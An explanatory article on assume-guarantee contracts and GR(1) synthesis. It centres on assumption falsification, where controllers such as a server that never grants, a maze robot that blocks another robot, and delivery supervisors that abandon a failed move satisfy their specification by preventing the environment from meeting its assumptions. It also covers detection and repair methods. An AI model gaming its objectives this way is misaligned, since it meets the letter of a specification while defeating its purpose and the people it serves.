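Lamport and Abadi prove that circular reasoning is sound when the environment assumptions are safety properties and some technical conditions hold. The guarantees may include liveness. They keep the main assumption a safety property and move any liveness expected of the environment into the guarantee, as a condition on the component's own liveness promises. Others have looked for rules that cover liveness assumptions directly. According to *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015), Pnueli used a form of induction,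 Stark gave a rule for liveness properties with non-circular dependencies, and McMillan gave one for circular dependencies. The paper's own method constructs contracts in which liveness goals may depend on one another, but not circularly.

### Components without inputs and outputs

Everything so far assumes that either a component or its environment controls each signal. Physical parts often have no such division; a resistor, for example, relates a voltage to a current without making either one the input. Westman and Nyberg (2017), in *Conditions of contracts for separating responsibilities in heterogeneous systems*, ask what a contract must require of each side in such cases.

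They begin with a weakness in the usual condition, B ∩ A ⊆ G. A component that allows no histories at all satisfies it, because the empty set is a subset of every guarantee. Such a component corresponds to a set of contradictory equations. Receptiveness normally excludes it, but receptiveness applies only after somebody has decided which signals are inputs. Westman and Nyberg replace it with two pairs of conditions:

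- The component must satisfy A ∩ B ⊆ G and A ∩ G ⊆ B.
- The environment must satisfy Env ⊆ A and Env ∩ G ≠ ∅.

Together these conditions ensure that B ∩ Env lies inside G and is not empty. The second condition on the component is also necessary if the supplier has to work without seeing the environment. The environment may share only one history with G, and that could be any history in A ∩ G, so the component has to allow all of them.

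Their example is a fuel gauge. A float in a tank moves a slider on a resistor supplied with 5 volts, and a meter displays the fuel level. The meter's contract assumes that the measured voltage divided by 5 equals the fraction of the tank that is full. It guarantees that the display equals the level in the tank. A meter that displays the measured voltage divided by 5 meets both conditions. The tank and its electronics meet theirs because they produce the right voltage and do not constrain the display.

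A fuel meter that always displays "half full" and also fixes the measured voltage at 2.5 volts shows why the second condition matters. In every history that this meter allows and that satisfies the assumption, the tank is half full, so the display is correct. The meter meets the usual objective by excluding every other fuel level, even though the fuel level is what it was meant to report. It fails Westman and Nyberg's second condition, because a history with the tank, voltage and display all at 30 per cent is in A ∩ G but not in B.

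The two conditions on the component also rule out some ordinary designs. Together they require A ∩ B = A ∩ G, so within the assumption the component must allow everything that the guarantee allows. The server in the first example would have to leave its output open when neither input arrives, so an ordinary server that always withholds the grant in that case would fail. Westman and Nyberg therefore propose the conditions for cases where the division into inputs and outputs is uncertain, and note that the conditions may not apply elsewhere.

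### What the implication does not enforce

*Contract Theories* lists the principle that "components cannot constrain their environment". Lamport and Abadi make the same point with the example of a keyboard. A designer may assume that the user never presses two keys at once, but cannot require it, because the system does not control the user's fingers. Both statements restrict what counts as a component without adding anything to the formula the component must satisfy.

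Receptiveness enforces the principle only in a narrow sense. A receptive component cannot refuse an input, but its outputs may still affect which inputs arrive. For example, a server's contract might assume that requests keep coming and that the client waits for a grant before sending another request. A server that never grants is receptive, because it accepts any sequence of requests. But a client that waits for grants will send it at most one request, so the requests do not keep coming. None of the server's behaviors B satisfy the assumption A, so B ∩ A is empty and the server satisfies the contract whatever the guarantee is. Automatically constructed controllers can exploit the implication in this way.

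Whether the one-step-longer form rejects this server depends on the guarantee. If the guarantee requires a grant at the step after each request, the server breaks it while the assumption could still come true, so the form rejects that history. If the guarantee requires only that a grant comes eventually, no finite history breaks it, so the form accepts the server, as E ⇒ M does. The plain implication is still used, for example in *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026).

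Checking compatibility exposes the faulty assumption before anyone builds the server. If the server never grants, no sequence of requests satisfies the assumption, so the assumption is not receptive to the grant signal. But the check compares whole sequences and does not account for which side moves first. As an artificial example, suppose a contract for a single step assumes that the request and the grant differ. Whatever the value of the grant, some request differs from it, so the contract is compatible. Yet a server that sees the request first can copy it, so that the assumption always fails.

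## How an agent can satisfy a specification by defeating its assumptions

A contract of the form "assumption implies guarantee" requires nothing of a component once the assumption is false. A component that can make the assumption false can therefore satisfy its contract without doing its job. Researchers call this *assumption falsification*. Bloem and colleagues compare it to a coach who promises a team's owners to win a match, provided no player gets injured. The coach can keep this promise by working hard to win, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

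### Synthesis as a game

Synthesis tools turn a specification into an infinite game, which the agent wins if the resulting history satisfies the specification. Each position records the current inputs and outputs. The environment chooses the next inputs, then the agent sees them and chooses the next outputs. The tool finds the positions from which the agent can win and, if these include the starting positions, returns a winning strategy.

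GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1, is a class of specifications for which tools can solve this game efficiently. *Spectra* (Maoz and Ringert, 2019) defines a GR(1) specification by three kinds of condition on each side.

| Kind | Assumption about the environment | Guarantee by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| initial | θᵉ limits the first inputs | θˢ limits the first outputs |
| safety | ρᵉ limits the next inputs, given the current inputs and outputs | ρˢ limits the next outputs, given the current inputs and outputs and the next inputs |
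| liveness | each of J₁ᵉ, …, Jₙᵉ holds infinitely often | each of J₁ˢ, …, Jₘˢ holds infinitely often |

The safety assumption ρᵉ can include the agent's current outputs, so the agent's latest action can affect which inputs the environment is allowed to send next.

Under the plain implication, the agent owes its guarantees only if the environment keeps all its assumptions forever. Maoz and Ringert use a stricter winning condition:

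(θᵉ → θˢ)
∧ (θᵉ → G(H ρᵉ → ρˢ))
∧ ((θᵉ ∧ G ρᵉ) → ((G F J₁ᵉ ∧ … ∧ G F Jₙᵉ) → (G F J₁ˢ ∧ … ∧ G F Jₘˢ)))

Here H ρᵉ means that the environment has kept its safety assumptions at every step so far. The middle line requires the agent to keep its safety guarantees as long as that holds, even if the environment later breaks a liveness assumption. The last line is still an ordinary implication, so an agent that can make a liveness assumption fail does not have to meet its liveness guarantees. According to the Spectra user guide from Tel Aviv University, the language's designers chose the strict condition because it usually produces controllers that try to meet their guarantees instead of forcing the environment to break an assumption.

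### One failure out of four

Bloem and colleagues summarise the plain implication in a table of payoffs for the agent. The numbers only rank the outcomes.

| | Assumption broken | Assumption kept |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee broken | 1 | 0 |
| Guarantee kept | 1 | 1 |

The agent fails only if it breaks the guarantee while the assumption holds. The other three outcomes are equally good under the specification, including the one in which the assumption is false and the agent breaks the guarantee.

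Sometimes the environment breaks an assumption without any help from the agent. For example, a flight control system might have to work only if fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If a 101st plane arrives, the system may stop serving any of them, even though it could still serve most. The system did not cause the extra plane to arrive, but an agent that forces the environment to break an assumption receives the same payoff of 1.

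### A server that never grants

In the main example from Bloem and colleagues, clients keep sending requests but wait for each grant, and the server must grant each request at the next step. If the server never grants anything, a client has three possibilities.

| What the client does | Do requests keep coming? | Does the client wait for each grant? |
|---|---|---|
| sends no requests | no | yes |
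| sends one request and waits | no | yes |
| sends a second request | possibly | no |

Each row contains a "no", so the server satisfies the specification whatever the client does. The server has made all further requests illegal by withholding the grant.

The strict GR(1) condition gives the same results here as the one-step-longer form of a contract. Both rule out this server but allow it once Bloem and colleagues weaken the guarantee to G(request → F grant), because waiting then violates no safety guarantee.

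In the original example, the designer could delete the assumption because the server can meet the guarantee without it, but other tasks are impossible without an assumption.

### A robot that blocks another robot

*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes such a task. Two robots share a maze with three columns and two rows. One robot is the agent, and the other is part of the environment.

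| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper row | agent's goal | free | other robot's goal |
| Lower row | other robot's start and goal | free | agent's start and goal |

Walls separate the two rows except in the middle column, so both robots have to use that column to change rows. In each step the other robot moves first and then the agent moves, each by at most one cell. Neither can enter an occupied cell. The agent must visit both of its goals infinitely often.

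If the other robot parked in the middle column forever, the agent could never cross. The designer therefore assumes that the other robot also visits both of its own goals infinitely often, which requires it to repeatedly leave the middle column. This assumption makes the specification realizable. The researchers gave the problem to slugs, a GR(1) synthesis tool. The table shows one possible run under the strategy the designer intended and one under the strategy slugs returned.

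| Step | Other robot | Agent, intended strategy | Agent, strategy from slugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | lower left | lower right | lower right |
| 1 | lower middle | waits | waits |
| 2 | upper middle | lower middle | lower middle |
| 3 | upper right, a goal | upper middle | lower left |
| 4 | waits | upper left, a goal | stays in lower left |
| later | returns to lower left | returns to lower right | stays in lower left forever |

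The last entry for the other robot applies only to the intended strategy. Under the strategy from slugs, the agent occupies the lower left cell, so the other robot can never return there. If the other robot delays at the start, the agent moves into the middle column and stays there forever. In both cases the assumption fails and the agent wins without ever visiting its upper left goal. The strict condition makes no difference, because the goals of both robots are liveness conditions.

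Majumdar and colleagues report that tools such as slugs regularly produce strategies of this kind. Their algorithm excludes them by requiring the agent to leave the environment some way to meet its liveness assumptions.

The assumption in the maze is a mixed outcome in the sense of Garrabrant's Cartesian frames. The agent can prevent it by blocking a cell, but cannot ensure it, because the other robot might never move. If the environment alone decided whether an assumption held, the agent could not defeat it.

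### Permission and incentive

In both examples the specification permits the agent to block, but the agent does not necessarily gain by blocking. In the payoff table, serving and blocking each score 1 under the plain implication, so whether an agent blocks depends on how it chooses among strategies that satisfy the specification.

In a synthesis tool, that choice can depend on trivial details. In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, the tool slugs generated controllers for a coffee machine from the same specification with its variables listed in 40 different random orders. It returned a four-state cycle for 22 of the orders and a five-state version, also correct but with one redundant action, for the other 18. A tool may also look for a small circuit, and Bloem and colleagues warn that such an optimisation can exploit whatever freedom the implication leaves. A server that never grants needs no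 memory, while one that grants one step after each request needs one bit. A tool that minimised memory would therefore choose the first over the second, although a server that grants at every step also needs no memory and keeps the guarantee.

Suppose every grant carries a penalty of 1 and, among the strategies that satisfy the specification, the agent chooses the one with the lowest penalty. The client sends a request at every odd-numbered step for as long as it is allowed to. The agent then chooses the strategy of the server that never grants.

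| Server | Payoff under the implication | Cost over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| grants one step after each request | 1 | 50 |
| never grants | 1 | 0 |

The agent now strictly prefers to block. Any positive cost of serving would be enough, because the implication gives serving no advantage over blocking. If the designer also gave the server a reward of 2 for each request it served, serving would net 1 per request and the agent would prefer to serve.

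The cost of grants gives the server an incentive to block only because the server can influence whether the assumption holds. Suppose the designer still assumes that requests keep coming, but drops the condition that clients wait for a grant. A client can then keep sending requests to a server that never grants them, so the assumption holds, the guarantee fails and the server violates the specification. With the same cost per grant, the cheapest correct server is now the one that grants each request. Under the original specification, withholding grants saves money and is still permitted, because it stops the client from sending the requests that the assumption requires.

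Even without any cost, the specification can favour blocking if the agent has no other way to guarantee success. Suppose that the assumption stays the same but the guarantee becomes G(grant ↔ X request), which requires each grant signal to predict the next request. No server can do this. If a server always leaves the client a way to keep the assumption, the client can falsify one prediction and keep the assumption from then on, so the server loses. A server that never grants still satisfies the implication because it blocks the assumption. The tool therefore reports that the specification is realizable, even though blocking is the only way to win.

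The formal result is therefore only that a specification has manipulative solutions whenever the agent can prevent the specification's assumption from holding. It does not show that the agent will choose one. The agent has a reason to do so if the rest of the objective penalizes serving more than blocking, or if the agent cannot be sure of succeeding by serving. Neither condition follows from the form of the implication, so a designer has to check the rest of the objective and the agent's abilities. For agents that learn, causal models of their incentives address the same question.

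### The well-separation test

Before running the synthesis, a designer can check whether a specification lets the agent win by forcing the environment to break its assumptions. A specification is *well-separated* if the agent cannot do this from any reachable state. *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications* (Maoz and Ringert, 2016) presents a test for this property, which checks whether the agent could still win if its goal were impossible.

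The test replaces the agent's initial and safety guarantees with "true", which any behaviour satisfies, and its liveness guarantee with "false", which no behaviour satisfies. The agent can then win only by making the assumptions fail. An ordinary GR(1) algorithm computes the states from which it can do this. If the game can reach any of them, the specification is not well-separated.

The server that never grants requests wins this modified game, as it won the original, so its specification fails the test. If the only assumption is that requests keep coming, the client can satisfy it by continuing to send them. The server then loses the modified game, so the specification passes.

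The Tel Aviv University guide applies the test to a robot forklift, whose sensors belong to the environment and whose motor and fork belong to the agent. The specification makes five assumptions:

1. The forklift is at a station infinitely often.
2. If the motor is stopped, the station sensor keeps its value at the next step.
3. If the fork lifts, the cargo sensor is off at the next step.
4. If the fork drops its load, the cargo sensor is on at the next step.
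5. If the forklift reverses, the cargo sensor is off at the next step.

Each assumption sounds reasonable by itself, but assumptions 1 and 2 together allow the agent to win the modified game, because a forklift that stops away from a station will never find one. They form a *core*, a minimal set of assumptions that makes the specification fail the test. A specification can have several cores. Assumptions 4 and 5 form another, because they require the cargo sensor to be both on and off at the next step if the forklift drops its load while reversing.

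The core consisting of 1 and 2 shows a mistake in the division between agent and environment. The specification assumes that the environment will ensure a station is reached, although this depends largely on the motor, which the agent controls.

Maoz and Ringert classify the failures with a label in two parts. One part describes where the agent can defeat the assumptions:

- *P-all*: it can do so whatever legal inputs the environment starts with.
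- *P-reach*: it can do so only from some of the states that the game can reach.

The other part names the kind of assumption the environment has to break: *E-ini* for initial, *E-safe* for safety and *E-just* for liveness assumptions. Dropping a load while reversing works from any state and leaves no legal next input, so it is a case of P-all and E-safe. Stopping away from a station is a case of P-reach and E-just. It works only if the station sensor is off at some point, so the environment can prevent it by keeping the sensor on forever.

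Maoz and Ringert analysed 79 specifications and concluded that non-well-separation is a common problem. In *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert call it a known quality issue and synthesise controllers that avoid exploiting it.

A specification can pass the test and still be incomplete. In an experiment with a real Lego forklift, Maoz and Ringert found that a synthesized controller tried to lift cargo it had already lifted, which destroyed the lifting mechanism. The specification lacked a guarantee against lifting twice, and the failure involved no assumption.

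### Robot supervisors that stop retrying

A failed test means a winning strategy could defeat the assumptions, but the tool may not return one that does. In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, David Conner and a team at Christopher Newport University examined both the specifications and the resulting strategies. They used slugs to generate supervisors, which select what a robot should do next. A supervisor activates one capability at a time, such as moving or grabbing an item, and the environment then reports whether the capability completed or failed.

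The team tested a coffee machine, a puzzle in which a farmer takes a wolf, a goat and some corn across two rivers, a simulated delivery robot with and without doors to open, and a quadcopter. For each task they compared two ways of encoding the capabilities as variables. In most cases they also repeated the synthesis with 20 or 40 random orders of the variables. After each synthesis, an automatic audit searched the strategy for violations of the activation protocol, dead ends, and *traps*, which are loops from which the supervisor can never reach its goal.

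The main difficulty was handling failures. If the environment can report failure every time, no supervisor can guarantee that it will finish, so the team tried two ways of relaxing the specification.

*Fair-Outcome* adds an assumption for each capability that can fail:

G F(active → X completed)

The assumption is meant to ensure that repeated attempts eventually succeed. But the condition inside the brackets is also true whenever the capability is inactive. In the river puzzle, the supervisor has to log each failed crossing before retrying, and the crossing capability is inactive during logging. The environment can therefore make every crossing fail without breaking the assumption, so no winning strategy exists. The coffee machine can retry immediately, so its specification remained realizable.

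The team then added a *pending flag*, which turns on when the supervisor activates a capability and stays on until the capability completes. The assumption becomes:

G F(pending → X completed)

Logging a failure no longer satisfies this condition, but the supervisor can now defeat the assumption as follows:

1. The supervisor activates the move capability, and the flag for moving turns on.
2. The environment reports that the move failed.
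3. The supervisor switches to other capabilities and never tries to move again.
4. The environment can report an outcome only for an active capability, so the move never completes and the flag never turns off.
5. The assumption is now false forever, and the supervisor no longer has to reach its goal.

The supervisor defeats the assumption about its environment, as the silent server did with the assumption about its clients. It can do this because the assumption depends on a flag that the supervisor controls and on attempts that only the supervisor can make.

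*System-Goal* makes no assumption about success. It weakens the guarantee instead:

G F(goal reached ∨ a capability fails)

If only finitely many failures occur, the supervisor must reach its goal. The table compares System-Goal without a pending flag to both versions of Fair-Outcome.

| Task | System-Goal | Fair-Outcome | Fair-Outcome with pending flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee machine | passed audit | passed audit | not well-separated, passed audit |
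| River puzzle | passed audit | no winning strategy | not well-separated, passed audit |
| Delivery without doors | not well-separated, passed audit | no winning strategy | not well-separated, trap |
| Delivery with doors | not well-separated, passed audit | no winning strategy | not well-separated, trap |
| Quadcopter | passed audit | passed audit | not well-separated, trap |

For delivery with doors, the Fair-Outcome results come from only one encoding, because no runs of the other finished within the ten-hour limit. The quadcopter could pass under plain Fair-Outcome because its goal was either to finish the mission or to end it after a failure, so it never had to retry until it succeeded.

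All the traps were cases of assumption falsification. Under Fair-Outcome, the supervisor's liveness guarantee is to reach the goal infinitely often, which it never does in a trap. A strategy that enters a trap can therefore be winning only if every infinite run inside the trap breaks an assumption. In one delivery strategy, for example, the supervisor ends up in a three-state loop where it keeps trying to place items and never moves the robot again.

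Fair-Outcome with the pending flag failed the well-separation test in all five tasks, but led to traps in only three. In the coffee machine and the river puzzle, the specification allowed slugs to abandon a capability, but the strategies it returned passed the audit. In delivery without doors, slugs returned a strategy with a trap in all 44 trials, across both encodings and 22 variable orders. The specification didn't penalize finishing the delivery, so a tool can make the same bad choice every time even when the specification doesn't favor it.

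Other problems in the study did not involve a supervisor defeating its assumptions. In delivery without doors, every generated specification failed the well-separation test, even under System-Goal, because of an assumption that the robot never carries two items at once. The supervisor has its own rule against grabbing an item while carrying another, but the test removes the agent's safety guarantees, so the agent in the test can grab twice. The team rewrote the assumption to restrict the next state instead of the current one, and compared seven pairs of specifications. This problem disappeared from all seven, and slugs returned the same strategies as before. Five of the specifications became well-separated, but the two that used Fair-Outcome with the pending flag still failed the test and produced the same traps.

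System-Goal also has a loophole, because an endless series of failures satisfies its guarantee. A robot could go on using a gripper that keeps failing and never deliver anything. The objective counts this bad input as a success, even though it contains no assumption about success for the supervisor to defeat. An agent that could influence how often its gripper failed could exploit this. Every System-Goal strategy that the team turned into a working controller passed the audit, but the audit checks only that a path to the goal remains open, so a supervisor can pass without ever taking that path.

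The team also tried to repair Fair-Outcome by adding a liveness guarantee that the supervisor keeps retrying any pending capability. In the delivery task without doors, slugs returned the same transitions as before, including the trap. The new guarantee was on the same side of the implication as the goal, so a supervisor that broke the assumption no longer had to satisfy either. The team suggests instead using safety rules for retrying, with explicit conditions for giving up. Under the strict GR(1) condition, a supervisor would still have to follow those rules after defeating a liveness assumption.

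## Synthesis methods that leave the environment able to act

Under the plain implication, an agent does as well by breaking an assumption as by meeting its guarantee. Bloem and colleagues suggest a different ranking for agents that work alongside other components or people. Keeping both the assumption and the guarantee scores 1, keeping only the guarantee 0.75, keeping only the assumption 0.25, and breaking both 0. Most synthesis methods rule out certain assumptions or strategies instead of maximising such a score, and they differ in how much they still let the agent block the environment.

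*Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans* (Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem, 2015) describes a robot that must patrol between two rooms joined by a door. The designer assumes that the door is open infinitely often and that it never opens while the robot stands just inside it. The robot can therefore stand there while the door is closed and never patrol again.

Suppose a person operates the door, and the robot has to cross infinitely often. The robot can block the door by standing in front of it, or it can wait beside the door. If it waits beside the door, it crosses in one move as soon as the door opens, and the door then closes.

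### Strict implication

Strict implication, the usual winning condition for GR(1), prevents blocking only where the agent would first have to break a safety guarantee, as with the server that must grant each request at the next step. It also correctly makes the specification unrealizable for the server that had to predict each request, because a client can falsify a prediction before the server has blocked anything.

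The requirement that the robot cross is a liveness guarantee, so strict implication lets the robot block the door forever. Adding deadlines does not necessarily help. Suppose the designer assumes that the door opens at least once every 50 steps and requires the robot to cross at least once every 100. A robot that blocks the door from the start still satisfies the specification, because the person misses the 50-step deadline before the robot misses the 100-step deadline.

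### Assumptions the environment can keep unaided

Chatterjee and colleagues put a condition on the assumption itself. The environment must have a strategy that keeps it whatever the agent does. In their example of the server with a cancel input, the assumption that cancel is low at some point strictly after each request passes the test, because the clients alone set that signal. So does a weaker version:

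G(request → X F(¬cancel ∨ grant))

This version excuses the clients from lowering cancel once they have received a grant.

Weakening an assumption as far as possible can impose restrictions the designer never asked for. Suppose a device must switch its output on one step after each input, and must never leave it on for two steps in a row. It needs the assumption that inputs never arrive in consecutive steps. A weaker assumption is that either inputs never arrive in consecutive steps or the output at some point comes on without an input one step earlier. A device that ever switched on unprompted would make this weaker assumption true, and would then have to meet its requirements even if inputs arrived at every step, which is impossible. The weaker assumption therefore forbids unprompted outputs.

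Chatterjee and colleagues therefore look for restrictions on the environment's moves in the game. For safety, they forbid every environment move after which the two sides could no longer succeed together. An algorithm can find these moves in polynomial time. For liveness, they mark certain moves as fair, meaning that if the environment keeps reaching a state where it could make such a move, it must keep making it. Finding the smallest sufficient set of fair moves is NP-hard, but finding a sufficient set from which no move can be dropped is easier.

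An environment that can satisfy an assumption from the start may be unable to satisfy it later. Suppose a robot can lock the storeroom, and the assumption is that a person is in the corridor infinitely often. The person can satisfy the assumption by never entering the storeroom, but if they enter once, the robot can lock them in and make it fail. In *Synthesis of Live Behaviour Models*, D'Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues (2010) rule this out by requiring that the agent cannot force the assumption to fail from any state of the environment model. They call this condition *assumption compatibility*, and it resembles the well-separation test of Maoz and Ringert.

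D'Ippolito and colleagues' own factory example fails the requirement. A robot arm moves products between an in tray, an oven, a drill, a press and an out tray, and must keep finishing products of two types. The designer assumes that raw products of both types keep arriving. To keep the model finite, each finished product returns to the in tray as a raw one. An arm that does nothing therefore stops the supply, which breaks the assumption and so satisfies the specification. D'Ippolito and colleagues recommend assuming only that every product placed on the out tray eventually reappears on the in tray, which the environment can ensure by itself.

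The designer can repair the door example in the same way, by assuming

G F(door open ∨ robot in front of the door).

Blocking the door no longer breaks the assumption, so the robot still has to cross. But Ehlers and colleagues object that such exceptions can be numerous and hard to find, and that writing them all out would defeat the purpose of synthesis. The alternative is to keep the assumption as it is and restrict the agent's strategy.

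### Assumption-preserving controllers

D'Ippolito and colleagues call a controller *assumption-preserving* if it never prevents the environment from satisfying the assumption. More exactly, after any finite history, if some continuation in the environment model satisfies both the assumption and the agent's safety goal for some choice of the agent's actions, then some continuation under the controller must satisfy the assumption.

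They also define a weaker *best-effort* test, which compares a controller only with other correct controllers. Suppose a controller enters a branch where the environment could keep its assumption but the agent could no longer reach its goal. Any correct controller in that branch has to block the environment from keeping its assumption, so this one passes the best-effort test. It is not assumption-preserving, because it chose to enter that branch.

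If the assumption is compatible with the environment in every state, every correct controller is assumption-preserving. Bloem and colleagues consider this condition rather strong. D'Ippolito and colleagues treat it as desirable, but their algorithm also accepts specifications that don't meet it, so it may still return a controller that prevents the environment from satisfying the assumption.

### Non-conflicting strategies

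Majumdar and colleagues build the restriction into the search for a strategy. Let H be the set of infinite histories that a strategy allows, A the set of histories that satisfy the liveness assumptions, and pre(·) the set of all finite beginnings of the histories in a set. A winning strategy is *non-conflicting* if

pre(H) = pre(H ∩ A).

Every finite history that the strategy allows must have some continuation, also allowed by the strategy, in which the environment meets its liveness assumptions. A strategy that has the robot block the door forever fails this condition, because no such continuation exists once the robot is in position.

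No condition on single histories can replace this one. Suppose the person has a bell that they can ring at any step, and a robot blocks the door forever. For any history this robot allows, we can define a second robot that blocks the door only while the person follows the pattern of rings in that history, and moves beside the door for good at the first departure. The second robot allows the chosen history, but it is non-conflicting because the person can depart from the pattern at any step. Every history of the first robot is therefore a history of some non-conflicting robot, so any condition on single histories that all non-conflicting robots satisfy is also satisfied by the first robot.

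Whether a strategy is non-conflicting depends on what else could have happened at each point. Majumdar and colleagues note that a *branching-time* logic can express this condition because it can refer to alternative futures, but no GR(1) specification can. They therefore had to change the algorithm.

### How the algorithm changes

Suppose there is one liveness assumption and one liveness guarantee. Let Asm and Goal be the sets of game states where each is met. Pre(P) is the set of states from which the agent can force the next state into P. The ordinary algorithm computes

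νZ μY νX [ (Goal ∩ Pre(Z)) ∪ Pre(Y) ∪ (Pre(X) ∖ Asm) ].

The symbol μ means "start with no states and keep adding", and ν means "start with all states and keep removing". The three parts of the formula describe three ways a state can be winning: the agent is at its goal and can stay among winning states, it can force a step closer to the goal, or the assumption does not currently hold and the agent can wait. The last part does not distinguish between waiting for the door to open and preventing it from opening.

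Majumdar and colleagues replace it using a *conditional predecessor* operator:

CondPre(P, P′) = Pre∃(P) ∩ Pre(P ∪ P′).

Pre∃(P) contains the states from which at least one move leads into P, whoever makes it. A state passes if the play can reach P in one step and the agent can make sure that it at least reaches P or P′. The new formula has four nested fixed points:

νZ μY νX μW [ (Goal ∩ Pre(Z)) ∪ Pre(Y) ∪ (CondPre(W, X ∖ Asm) ∖ Asm) ].

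W grows from the empty set, so a waiting state enters it only if some finite path leads out of the waiting area, though the environment might never take that path.

A small version of the door example shows the difference. Here a robot that moves in front of the door stays there.

| State | Who moves | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| deciding | robot | beside, in front |
| beside | person | deciding (door stays shut), open |
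| open (assumption met) | robot | crossed |
| crossed (guarantee met) | person | deciding |
| in front | neither can change anything | in front |

In its first round, the ordinary algorithm adds the states "crossed", "deciding" and "in front". "Deciding" qualifies because the robot can move in front of the door, where the assumption never holds. The algorithm adds "beside" only in the second round, after "open", because the person might open the door. The resulting strategy uses the moves that the algorithm finds earliest, so the robot blocks the door.

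The new algorithm adds only "crossed" in its first round. In the second round it adds "open", then "beside", because the person can open the door from there, and then "deciding", because the robot can move beside the door. It never adds "in front", which has no way out, so the robot waits beside the door.

When there are several assumptions and guarantees, the algorithm works through the guarantees in turn. It also requires every history that meets the guarantees to meet the assumptions. If an assumption could fail in such a history, the designer can add it to the guarantees. This does not change which histories count as a win, because the agent has to meet the guarantees only when all the assumptions hold.

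The worst-case number of symbolic steps is of the same order as for ordinary GR(1) synthesis, but in practice the search took longer. Majumdar and colleagues added the algorithm to slugs and ran it on larger versions of their maze with two robots. They also tested a modified maze in which the other robot could move two cells at a time and jump over the agent, so that the agent could not block it.

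| Maze (columns × rows) | Can the agent block? | Ordinary algorithm | Non-conflicting algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | yes | 10 states, under 1 s | 46 states, under 1 s |
| 3 × 20 | yes | 64 states, 21 s | 5,799 states, 201 s |
| 63 × 2 | yes | 397 states, under 1 s | 14,259 states, 32 s |
| 3 × 20 | no | 3,926 states, 37 s | 6,000 states, 163 s |
| 63 × 2 | no | 4,938 states, 2 s | 15,465 states, 54 s |

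The ordinary algorithm returned a blocking strategy wherever one was possible. Its small strategies in the first three rows are therefore not a fair comparison, because they do not leave the environment able to act. The last two rows better show the increase in strategy size, which was a factor of about 4 in the tall maze and 27 in the wide one.

### Cooperative and kind controllers

Ehlers and colleagues had earlier used a similar requirement. Their *cooperative* controllers must always leave a continuation in which the environment satisfies all its assumptions, including the safety ones. The algorithm first deletes every agent move that leaves the environment no legal reply. It then requires a path from every winning position to each of the environment's liveness goals. The controller cycles through these goals as well as its own, so it regularly gives the environment a chance to meet them.

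In one test, a robot patrolled a 15-by-8 grid with a moving obstacle, such as a person. The designer assumed that the obstacle would eventually move away if the two stayed next to each other for long. With the ordinary controller, the robot often went to trap the obstacle in a corner instead of heading for its goal. A cooperative controller may corner the obstacle only temporarily. On a 32-by-32 maze with about two million game positions, ordinary synthesis took 28 seconds and cooperative synthesis took 464.

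No cooperative controller exists if the environment can get itself into a dead end that the agent cannot prevent. For such cases, Ehlers and colleagues suggest that the agent follow an ordinary strategy until it reaches a position where a cooperative one exists, and then switch.

Gorenstein and colleagues also synthesise *kind controllers*, which never prevent the environment from satisfying any of its assumptions. They add fast heuristics for detecting specifications that allow a controller to do this, and evaluate their work on benchmarks from the literature.

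These methods class a controller as either cooperative or not. *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer) distinguishes 14 levels of cooperation, according to what the agent can enforce and what it always leaves possible. One motivating case is a flight stabiliser that adds small forces to a pilot's commands. It can work only if those commands are well behaved, so its specification assumes that they are. But the commands depend partly on the forces the stabiliser applies, so a stabiliser that provoked the pilot into erratic commands would satisfy the specification.

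They illustrate the levels with a computer supplier. After every breakdown, the supplier must eventually either deliver a new computer or get the old one working and bring free printing supplies. The contract assumes that traffic jams on the way to the customer always clear, and that a technician who can get there eventually fixes the computer. The supplier itself can also block the road.

| Supplier's behaviour | When does it keep its promise? | Can the assumptions still hold? |
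|---|---|---|
| blocks the road and does nothing else | never, once the computer breaks | no |
| blocks the road and delivers printing supplies | if the computer recovers by itself | no |
| sends a technician with printing supplies | whenever the assumptions hold | yes |
| delivers new computers and blocks the road | always | no |
| delivers new computers and leaves the road clear | always | yes |

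The supplier in the fourth row gains nothing from the roadblock, since it keeps its promise anyway. An unconditional guarantee therefore does not protect the environment from needless interference. Whether the third or fourth row is better depends on the application, since the third favours the assumptions and the fourth favours the guarantee.

For specifications in full temporal logic, finding a controller at the highest achievable level takes doubly exponential time, as ordinary synthesis does. The controller can move up a level during operation if the environment's behaviour allows it.

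### Obliging games and rational environments

Krishnendu Chatterjee, Florian Horn and Christof Löding introduced *obliging games* in 2010. In these games, the agent must meet its guarantee against every environment and also leave the environment able to meet its own goal, as in the last row of the table. Majumdar and colleagues point out that this is harder to achieve than non-conflictingness, because the agent must meet its guarantee whether or not the assumption holds. No robot can do this in the door example, because the person might never open the door.

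*Assume-admissible synthesis* gives each side its own objective and assumes that neither plays a dominated strategy. One strategy dominates another if it succeeds against every opponent that the other does, and at least one more. A robot that blocks the door forever never crosses, so waiting beside the door dominates blocking it. Blocking gains the agent nothing here because its objective is the guarantee itself, not an implication that becomes true when the environment's assumption fails.

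This approach requires the designer to solve a synthesis problem for each side and to assume that the environment is rational. Majumdar and colleagues describe this assumption as stronger than theirs, which is only that the environment meets its liveness conditions if the agent does not prevent it from doing so. A person who opens the door out of habit satisfies their assumption whether or not the habit is a good strategy.

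### Guiding the environment

In *Synthesis with Guided Environments*, Kupferman and Leshkowitz (2025) have the agent set some of its outputs and give the environment instructions for setting the rest. The instructions can depend on inputs that the agent cannot see.

The main example is a server for people who upload data to a cloud. The server must open the storage after each request but may not keep it open forever. Sensitive data must go into high-security storage, which costs more, and other data into ordinary storage. If users hide whether their data are sensitive, the server cannot choose the right storage with any ordinary strategy. A guided server opens the storage and tells users to remember whether their data are sensitive and choose the storage accordingly.

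Users remain free to give any input, so there is no assumption about their inputs that the server could make false. However, the specification depends on users following the instructions, which is reasonable only when they want the same result as the server.

Guidance can also demand a lot of memory from the environment. To copy a hidden signal after a delay of k steps, for example, the environment needs 2ᵏ memory states. Designers can limit this memory, in which case synthesis takes time doubly exponential in the length of the specification and exponential in the size of the memory.

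### A way out can be narrow

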